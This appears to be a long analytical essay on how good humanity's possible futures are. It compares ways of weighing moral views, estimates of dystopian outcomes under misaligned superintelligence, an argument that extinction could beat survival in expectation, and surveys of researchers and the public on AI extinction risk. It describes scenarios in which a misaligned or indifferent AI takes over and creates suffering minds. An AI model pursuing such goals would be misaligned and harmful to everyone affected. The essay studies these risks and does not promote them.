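They reject the first three methods because these depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s how large the universe is, anyone using one of these methods would have had to cut the unlimited view's weight in choices between ordinary outcomes to less than a billionth of what it had been. The discovery that the universe is big would be an absurd reason to dismiss a view on which size matters.

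Pairwise comparison, the method in the last row, relies on something that two views agree on. The view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling agree on every choice that involves only bads, so it seems fair to assume that the worst feasible future is equally bad on both. That future scores −1 on the unlimited view and −10,000 on the ceiling-only view, so the rater multiplies all the unlimited view's scores by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling put the ceiling in the same place, so she leaves their scores unchanged. The ambitious option is then about ten times as good as the safe one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's own calculation also strongly favours it.

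Another method, variance normalisation, starts from a fixed guess about how likely various futures are. The rater adjusts the units so that scores vary equally widely on every view, and choices in general matter no more on one view than on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the two options then score similarly, with the safe one slightly ahead.

That result depends on the initial guess. Suppose the rater gives the best feasible future a 10% chance, common-sense utopia 40%, the worst feasible future 1%, and extinction the rest. The ambitious option wins. If she lowers the chance of the worst feasible future to 0.1%, the safe option wins. Oddly, she becomes more cautious because she thinks disaster is less likely. A lower chance of the worst future makes scores on the view with only a ceiling vary less, so she has to scale them up to match the spread of scores on the other views.

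Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a strong conclusion, but they note that under the two methods they find most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unlimited view than on the other two. That view therefore has most of the influence when every option is better than extinction. Pairwise comparison seems to have the best rationale, since it relies on something the views have in common. But the unlimited view doesn't automatically determine the result under this method. The ambitious option has the higher average only if the rater's confidence in the unlimited view is at least about a fifth of her confidence in the view with only a ceiling. Her confidence in the view with both limits makes almost no difference.

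Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a method that avoids extreme futures. The rater assumes that all views agree on the difference in value between two familiar outcomes, such as the actual world and one in which somebody stubbed a toe today. But philosophers don't agree on which method is right, or even on whether comparing value across views means anything. If it doesn't, a rater can report what each view implies about the two options but can't combine the answers into one score.

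### How likely terrible futures are

Soares sorts futures into seven bins, from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia, and has published one of the few sets of explicit probabilities for them. If humans build a superintelligence whose goals differ from what they would ideally want, he puts the odds of an Unconscious Meh rather than a Conscious Meh at about 9 to 1. He gives each of the two dystopias less than 0.5%. He calls his numbers unstable and off the cuff.

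His main reason is that he expects such an AI to have no interest in minds. It would fill the universe with something dull, like tiny molecular shapes, and nobody would be there to suffer. He suspects that human consciousness resulted from accidents of evolution that AI training probably won't repeat. He also thinks the best and worst outcomes tend to come from beings whose values overlap with human ones, because only they would care what anyone feels, whether they want to prevent suffering or cause it.

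If indifference protects against the worst futures, an AI that shares some human values but lacks others might be more likely to lead to one than an AI that shares none. Soares's figures are consistent with this. For an imaginary humanity that never builds superintelligence and never meets aliens, his odds imply about a 1.4% chance of a Weak Dystopia, which is more than he allows if AI is misaligned.

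*Losing the Future*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar position. It points out that the chess computer Deep Blue played well without consciousness, and it argues that the most efficient way of making decisions wouldn't use pleasure and pain. It presents this as a guess. Soares co-wrote the book, so the page isn't independent support for his estimates.

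Sotala and Gloor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Pain guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so, since evolution found it. A superintelligence that needed worker robots might therefore build them to feel pain if that made them work better. The robots might feel little else. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight, while positive ones encourage people to play and to build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have a use for negative emotions but little use for positive ones.

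Nobody can settle this dispute without knowing what suffering requires. If quite simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create a lot of suffering by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, this would happen much less often.

Sotala and Gloor also describe routes to suffering other than indifference. An AI might care only about humans and ignore every other mind. It might run detailed simulations of people to study psychology, then delete them. Even an AI with benevolent aims might cause suffering to save time. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, so an AI that aimed to maximize happiness might use suffering robots to settle it if designing contented ones took longer.

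A terrible future could also come about without a superintelligence in charge. If most workers were copies of human minds running on computers, and anxious copies worked harder than happy ones, competition would favour the anxious copies. People might also want to be cruel. Romans staged gladiator fights as entertainment, and Sotala and Gloor imagine future games in which each player kills thousands of conscious characters.

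Some researchers conclude that s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The claim about severity follows quite easily from many moral views. The claim about probability is weaker, because it rests on a list of ways things could go wrong, without an estimate for any of them. The list shows that astronomical suffering isn't an absurd possibility, but not whether it is as likely as extinction or a thousand times less likely.

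There are also reasons for optimism, several of which Sotala and Gloor discuss themselves:

- Many people try to make the future good, and hardly anyone wants it to be bad for its own sake.
- One writer they cite, West, describes people as "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce cheap meat, so cheaper meat grown from cells could put an end to them.
- Even if only a small share of resources went to producing pleasure as efficiently as possible, it could outweigh all the suffering that arises by accident. Shulman used this argument to suggest that suffering is unlikely to exceed happiness overall.

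The historical evidence for the second point is mixed. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, but better ships had earlier made it possible to transport nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. Industrial methods also expanded farming so much that people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals in 2012. Efficiency helps the victims only when people can get what they want more efficiently by treating them well or doing without them.

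Shulman's argument is only about whether suffering exceeds happiness overall. In an s-risk, those suffering could be a small fraction of a huge population, so someone can think an s-risk quite probable even if they think a mostly unhappy future very unlikely.

Even a reliable estimate might not be precise enough. Soares's "less than 0.5%" covers both a chance of 0.4% and a chance of one in ten million. If a future scores −10,000, a 0.4% chance of it subtracts 40 points, which is enough to make almost any decision worse than extinction. A chance of one in ten million subtracts a thousandth of a point, which is negligible. Rounding to the nearest percentage point, which is sensible in most forecasts, would hide this difference.

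### Whether extinction could be better than continuing

If a small enough chance of a terrible future can push a decision's score below zero, it can do the same to the decision to go on existing. Forethought shows how little it takes for someone who thinks goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor:

1. Common-sense utopia, around one star, is already close to as good as a future can be.
2. Each additional star system full of suffering is as bad as the first.
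3. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach.
4. The worst feasible future is therefore more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best is good.
5. If humanity's survival carries a chance of more than one in 10<sup>22</sup> of leading to that future, survival is worse than extinction in expectation.

One in 10<sup>22</sup> is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. Nobody could responsibly claim to know that the risk is smaller than that. Disputing the probabilities is therefore a poor way to attack the argument, at least for someone who accepts the first four steps and goes by expected value.

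Forethought presents this as a problem for the view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find it strange that a view on which good futures are easy to reach is so likely to favour extinction. Someone sure of the first two steps might reply that a conclusion can be unwelcome and still be true. But few people are that sure, and there are several other replies.

One argument relies on uncertainty about the first step. Suppose a rater is equally confident in the view with only a ceiling and the view with no limits, and matches their scales by pairwise comparison. Each percentage point of probability for the worst feasible future then subtracts 100 points on both views, while each percentage point for the best feasible future adds 100 points on the view with no limits and almost nothing on the other. If she considers only those two futures and extinction, survival is better than extinction as long as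 the best future is more than twice as likely as the worst. If she were nine times as confident in the view with only a ceiling as in the view with no limits, the best future would have to be more than ten times as likely as the worst.

This is a considerable improvement, because the rating now depends on whether wonderful futures are sufficiently more likely than terrible ones, rather than on whether a terrible future has any realistic chance at all. There are decent reasons to think wonderful futures are sufficiently more likely. Forethought expects some future people to try to create as much good as possible and far fewer to try to create as much bad as possible. However, the reply relies on pairwise comparison. If the rater assumes instead that all views agree about the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, even a 1% chance of the worst future makes survival far worse than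 extinction. The reply also doesn't help someone who gives no credence to unlimited goods.

A second reply is about what people should do, whatever their views on value. Sotala and Gloor note that value systems disagree about trade-offs between extinction and suffering. Classical utilitarians, for whom 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives are exactly as bad as 10<sup>20</sup> happy ones are good, could accept an enormous amount of suffering in exchange for even more happiness. People with suffering-focused views would refuse. Sotala and Gloor suggest that both sides work on measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or suffering without increasing the other, or that reduce both.

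Even someone convinced that extinction would be better has reason to cooperate with others. Nearly everyone else would oppose her if she tried to cause it, and conflict between powerful groups is one way astronomical suffering could arise. She can also hold this rating without believing that she may act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a moral view can assign a value to every outcome without always recommending the best one. For example, it may forbid killing people even when killing them would lead to a better outcome. These points don't show that her rating is wrong, but they leave her very little to do about it except help make the future safer.

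The third reply is that extinction wouldn't end suffering. Wild animals would go on suffering on Earth, and so would any unhappy beings elsewhere. Human descendants might help them. Sotala and Gloor stress that a superintelligence with the right values could prevent almost any suffering within its reach, and humanity can't build one if it goes extinct. But the descendants might also do harm, for instance by taking wild animals to other planets. This reply therefore depends on the same judgement as the first, that people who shape the future are more likely to reduce suffering than to increase it.

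How humans died out would also matter. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, it would remain and might create workers and simulations that suffer. That future would be mass digital suffering, which scores far lower than extinction. Anyone who hoped that AI would end suffering by ending humanity would be relying on Soares's guess that such an AI creates nothing that can feel.

These replies should satisfy most people, but they don't refute the argument for someone who is confident that goods have a low ceiling and bads have no floor. Suppose she thinks that survival will lead to common-sense utopia, apart from a 0.1% chance of a future that scores −10,000. Survival then scores about −9.2. Halving the risk would raise that to −4.2, which is still worse than extinction. The risk would have to fall below about 0.008% before she could be glad, on balance, that humanity was continuing.

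The argument is weaker for people who ask only whether a future is good for humans. Everyone alive would lose the rest of their life in an extinction, and the terrible future to fear is one like permanent tyranny. If that future scores −0.4, its probability would have to be very high before people had no reason to go on.

### Two clusters or a wide spread

The shape of the whole distribution of possible futures also affects what is worth doing. Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to do good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad. If they form a continuous range, avoiding catastrophe is only part of the task.

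Forethought illustrates the difference with a choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make all later civilisation 5% less valuable, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids it, with *P*′ and *K*′ for the same quantities after the decision. The change in expected value is

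(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

For the world government this is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice because the first term is positive, even though the negative second term outweighs it. The rule would be safe to follow if all surviving civilisations ended up about equally valuable, because the second term would then always be close to zero.

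Soares expects something like this once anyone has built superintelligence. He is almost certain of a Strong Utopia if people succeed in giving it the goals they would ideally want, and almost certain of one of the Mehs if they fail. His certainty comes partly from how he defines success. An AI that simply did what its owners asked wouldn't fit either description, and the value of the future would then depend on the owners.

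Bostrom's own reason is that sufficiently good civilisations might all move towards the best possible course over time. Forethought answers with the example of an immortal dictator, who could make the world almost anything between very good and very bad, depending on what he wanted. He might learn what was morally right and not care, or avoid finding out so that he wouldn't have to change.

A better argument for convergence is based on how people spend money. Most selfish wants are fairly cheap to satisfy, so once people were astronomically rich, even a weak desire to do good might direct most of their spending. Forethought replies that some selfish wants have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others may have unlimited but mistaken moral ambitions, such as filling galaxies with temples to their god.

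Alternatively, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that every future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought's test is whether other likely uses that do some good achieve, on average, less than a thousandth as much per unit of resources as the best use. Some reports of extreme joy suggest the gap could be that large. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may do the same.

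Forethought also suggests imagining a choice between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would presumably refuse the gamble, which implies that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right.

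Even if the best use were a thousand times better than the rest, futures wouldn't have to form two clusters. Different groups might divide up the stars, and if 30% of the stars went to groups that put them to the best use, the future would achieve about 30% of its potential. This objection is strong because it only requires that no single group ends up with everything. A second objection is that someone unsure whether futures cluster should expect a mixture of the two distributions, which includes many futures in the middle. This wouldn't hold if the best futures were far more valuable in the cases where futures cluster, but Forethought considers several arguments for that and accepts none.

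A divided universe makes very bad futures easier to reach as well. Suppose that groups that create vast suffering control one star in a thousand, and that everyone else uses theirs as well as possible. If value has no limits and goods and bads count equally, this future scores 0.998. If goods have a ceiling but bads have no floor, and the rater scores the two separately, 10<sup>19</sup> star systems full of suffering make it far worse than extinction. On that view, many of the futures worse than extinction have flourishing civilisations around almost every star.

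## What experts and the public answer

On many views, whether humanity's survival is worth its risks depends on how much more likely wonderful futures are than terrible ones. Nobody can measure those probabilities, but several groups have asked researchers and the public to estimate similar ones.

### Four rounds of answers from AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest report in the longest-running series of such surveys. The respondents are researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

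| Asked in | Publication venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median probability that respondents gave each outcome in 2016: 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These figures add up to only 80% because each is a separate median, and the middle answer came from different people for different outcomes. By 2022, the median for extremely good had halved to 10%, while the median for extremely bad was still 5%.

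The 2023 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* show that calling someone an optimist means little. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among people who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Most respondents therefore spread their probabilities across different kinds of future instead of predicting one.

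Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median did not change. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the organisation wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents gave an average probability of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Across this question and two variants of it, the 1,489 answers averaged 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

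The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the answers changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question had already given at least 10%, so another 3% were enough to move the median. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

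The gap between the average and the median in 2024 also suggests that a minority is very worried. Suppose the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 15%. The remaining 26% must then have averaged about 50% to bring the overall average to 18.2%. Saying that "researchers think there is an 18% chance" would describe the respondents poorly, since it is possible that hardly any of them gave that answer.

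Respondents in 2024 also disagreed about which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

Another question comes closer to covering permanent tyranny. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. In 2024 the figure was around 70%, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. *Thousands of AI Authors* notes that people may be concerned about something because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so these figures don't show that researchers think tyranny is more likely than a takeover by AI. The question also doesn't cover whether the regime would ever fall.

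### How far the wording moves the answer

In 2023 every respondent answered the five-outcome question and one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts regards this as a check on its results, because each respondent could express the same worry in answer to two differently worded questions.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
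|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, but within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, however the question is worded. The table supports that claim but gives less reason to trust the exact numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also use it deliberately to kill everyone. The third row should therefore not be higher than the second, but it is. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is small, so chance may explain part of it. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster seem more probable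 by making it easier to imagine.

Changes in wording have much larger effects on the same researchers' forecasts of dates. In 2023, some respondents were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, and *Thousands of AI Authors* offers no firm explanation for the 69-year gap. People whose forecasts can shift by decades with the phrasing probably don't have a settled probability of extinction either.

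Other surveys have produced a wide range of answers:

- In 2019, another group put the same five outcomes to AI researchers and 524 of 2,652 replied. The median for extremely bad was 2%, less than half the figure in any AI Impacts round from 2016 to 2023.
- In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the people invited took part.
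- In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were pessimistic.
- Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction, and only up to 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%.

The last result is the most useful, because the question leaves out disempowerment and has a deadline. Both differences should lower the answer, so the AI experts' 3% is compatible with the 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' surveys. Neither explains why the superforecasters' answer was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Superforecasters are better at judging probabilities in general, but their track records come from events that happened within a few years, and no group has a track record on questions about human extinction.

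Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in a much smaller and simpler poll from October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report by Playtech. Some 48.5% expected AI to be very good or fairly good for humanity in the long run, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% (ten people) an extremely negative one. Many of those who expected a good outcome may also have feared extinction, as nearly half the optimists did in 2023, but they could choose only one answer, so the poll didn't record this.

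### Who answers

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 didn't respond. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how common that worry is.

In January 2024, Paul Christiano considered how much response bias could have affected the results in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the previous round. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 20%.

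In the latest round, in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. If a share *p* of all researchers is this worried, and they are *r* times as likely to reply as the others, their share among respondents is *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*). With *r* = 3, *p* is about 26%, so even with a bias that strong, about a quarter of the field would be this worried. If the others were three times as likely to reply, *p* would be about 76%.

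*Thousands of AI Authors* reports that in 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is good evidence against some biases, but it can't show what the people who didn't reply think about AI. The direction of any remaining bias isn't obvious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

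The method also probably underrepresents some of the people closest to the most advanced systems, the staff of frontier companies. Portfolio notes that these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, and at least one of their estimates is far higher than the typical answer in AI Impacts' survey. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and many of the interviewees work on safety. Their estimates are therefore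 worth reading for the reasoning behind them, but are very weak evidence of what people at these companies generally think.

Selection is even clearer in an audience that chose to attend a talk about a danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University with a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper mentions the choice to attend as a possible cause of the difference, along with slightly different wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The comparison can't separate these causes, but the audience's interest in the subject seems likely to be the main one.

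The same caution applies to the poll on Tegmark's scenarios held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. People who seek out an online poll about superintelligence have usually thought about it more than most, and have often already taken a side. Even the Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, relied partly on volunteers. Its organisers invited 826 people, either directly or after a nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 came through a public form or targeted outreach.

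Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not be a sample of experts on this question. They know how AI systems work and how quickly those systems have improved. But whether an extremely powerful technology turns out well for humanity also depends on governments, wars and economics, and AI researchers may know no more about these than other educated people.

### What the public answers

Pollsters have surveyed representative samples of the public, which largely avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. However, most of their questions are about the present or the next few years, and few are about how good the future will be.

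In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). 17% said it was extremely bad and 2% said extremely good. Respondents rated AI more favorably for themselves than for society, with 50% saying it was good for them and 49% saying it was bad.

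Respondents to the same poll rated the risk of several possible consequences of the growth of AI. One third saw a high risk of human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The second question is the closest any of these polls comes to comfortable dependence, and the answers suggest that many people fear such a future without expecting AI to kill anybody. But an answer of "high risk" doesn't show how bad the respondent thinks the loss would be if everybody were rich and content.

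A year earlier, more people seemed to expect the end of humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. In it, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

The two polls used different questions, so the drop from 53% to 33% doesn't show that fear declined. "Somewhat likely" sounds milder than "high risk", so more people may be willing to agree with it. But someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may well consider that a high risk and still not call extinction likely. Neither poll collected probability estimates, so neither can be compared with the researchers' median of 10%.

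Polls on the speed of AI development are more consistent. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain much of the spread. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Someone can want a slowdown because she expects a wonderful future and doesn't want to ruin it by hurrying.

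Experts and the public seem to disagree more about whether AI will do good. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Because the question covers only twenty years, someone who expects two decades of unemployment followed by centuries of abundance would give the same answer as someone who expects disaster.

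Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports on an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults in November 2026. Of those polled, 18% said fears that AI could get out of human control were definitely justified, another 41% said they were rather justified, and 31% considered them exaggerated. The fears were most common among people over 60, at 68%, and least common among those under 30, at 49%. In the American poll for ABC, by contrast, younger people were more negative. The questions differed, so this may reflect a difference between fearing loss of control and disliking what AI does to society, rather than a difference between the countries.

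### What one 5% can mean

Suppose a researcher assigns a 70% probability to good outcomes, 25% to neutral or mildly bad ones and 5% to extremely bad ones. We can turn these probabilities into a rating by assuming that each good future is worth as much as a common-sense utopia that scores 0.8, and that neutral and mildly bad futures are worth about 0. Extinction is the example given for the worst answer option, but she may have something else in mind.

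| What she means by "extremely bad" | Its score | Rating of the whole prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.56 |
| Permanent tyranny | −0.4 | 0.54 |
| Mass digital suffering, with a floor on badness | −1 | 0.51 |
| Mass digital suffering, with no floor | −4 million | About −200,000 |

Her survey answers are identical in all four rows. If the worst thing she fears is extinction or tyranny, readers can treat her 5% as a moderate loss. If even a small part of that 5% is mass digital suffering and she sees no limit to badness, that part outweighs everything else in her answers. So readers can't tell from AI Impacts' results whether researchers expect the future to be better than extinction.

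More detailed categories would help. The Delphi study's organisers described each level of severity in terms of physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and harm to things like rights, democracy and wellbeing. This gives respondents a clearer idea of what they are rating, but no such description adds up everything good and bad in a whole future.

The words "for humanity" also leave out digital minds. In 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists about them, drawn from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that a digital mind will exist by 2030. Many expected that within a decade of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans.

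Capacity for welfare is how much these minds could enjoy or suffer, not how much they actually would. Little can be concluded from the respondents' slight lean towards good lives, because an average close to neutral can come from some people expecting bliss and others expecting torment. If even a few of those expecting torment are right, the outcome could be far worse than anything on AI Impacts' scale. The two surveys can't simply be combined, because one group judged the future of humanity, the other judged the future of digital minds, and neither was asked for a single rating of both.

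### How people judge extinction

The answer "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" also doesn't show why a respondent considers extinction bad. The reason might be the eight billion people who would die, or all the generations who would never live. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested which of these matters to people, with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students.

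The experimenters adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and everybody dying as the worst. The experimenters then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everybody dead.

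This amounts to asking people to score the 80% catastrophe on a scale where extinction is 0 and no catastrophe is 1. Anyone who thinks the second difference, between the 80% catastrophe and extinction, is greater must give a score above 0.5. Parfit thought it was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might then have a very long future. In the basic version of the main experiment, only 23% of participants agreed that the second difference was greater. For most of the others, the 80% catastrophe was more than half as bad as extinction.

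The result changed when the victims were zebras, and when people became unable to have children but nobody died. In both versions, nearly half of the participants found the total loss uniquely bad. The experimenters concluded that when humans die, people focus on the deaths and suffering, and neglect what comes afterwards. This fits the basic version, where going from 80% dead to everyone dead adds only the last 20% of the deaths.

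Another group read that humanity, if it wasn't wiped out, would have a very long future that was better than today's world in every conceivable way. Roughly three quarters of them found extinction uniquely bad. So a large share of the public does seem to care about future generations when told that their lives would be excellent.

That makes ordinary polls about extinction harder to interpret. They don't describe the future that would be lost, so most respondents are probably reacting mainly to the deaths of people alive now. A philosopher who counts trillions of unborn people could give the same answer for different reasons. The effect of the utopian description also doesn't show which judgement is more considered, since people may have corrected an oversight or just given the answer the description seemed to suggest. Participants were also told that the good future was certain, and nobody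 deciding about superintelligence can be promised that.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

The exchange rate between happiness and suffering affects ratings as much as the value of extinction does. Caviola and colleagues (2022) studied this exchange rate in *Population ethical intuitions*, using nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

In some of these experiments, participants judged what mix of happy and unhappy people would make a population's existence good overall, and they thought it needed more happy people than unhappy ones. This is a mild form of the suffering-focused view, but it can still change whether a world is judged good or bad. Someone who requires at least 60 happy people for every 40 unhappy ones counts each unhappy life one and a half times as much as a happy one. A world with 5.5 billion happy people and 4.5 billion unhappy ones scores plus 1 billion if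 the two count equally, but minus 1.25 billion with this weighting, so that person would consider it worse than an empty world.

Accepting such a rate is still very far from believing that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. The experiments are evidence that ordinary people don't hold that absolute view about unhappiness in general. They are weaker evidence about extreme cases, because a participant who accepts a few unhappy lives in a mostly happy population may be imagining ordinary misery rather than years of agony.

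Participants also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy people. Few seem to think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. If these judgements are right, the narrow reading of "good for humans", which counts only people alive now, leaves out something most people care about.

When populations differed in size, participants cared about both total and average welfare. Their concern for the average had a surprising result: they tended to prefer adding suffering people to a world where everyone already suffered more. For example, adding 1,000 people with a welfare of −50 to a world of 1,000 people at −100 raises the average to −75, but it lowers total welfare from −100,000 to −150,000 and makes nobody better off.

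Participants gave more weight to total welfare when the experimenters prompted them to reflect. This is a reason for caution about quick answers to survey questions about whole futures, because people's first reactions may rest on average welfare, a standard they would reject on further thought. The shift doesn't prove that the total view is correct, since participants might also reject the Repugnant Conclusion if they thought about it for longer.
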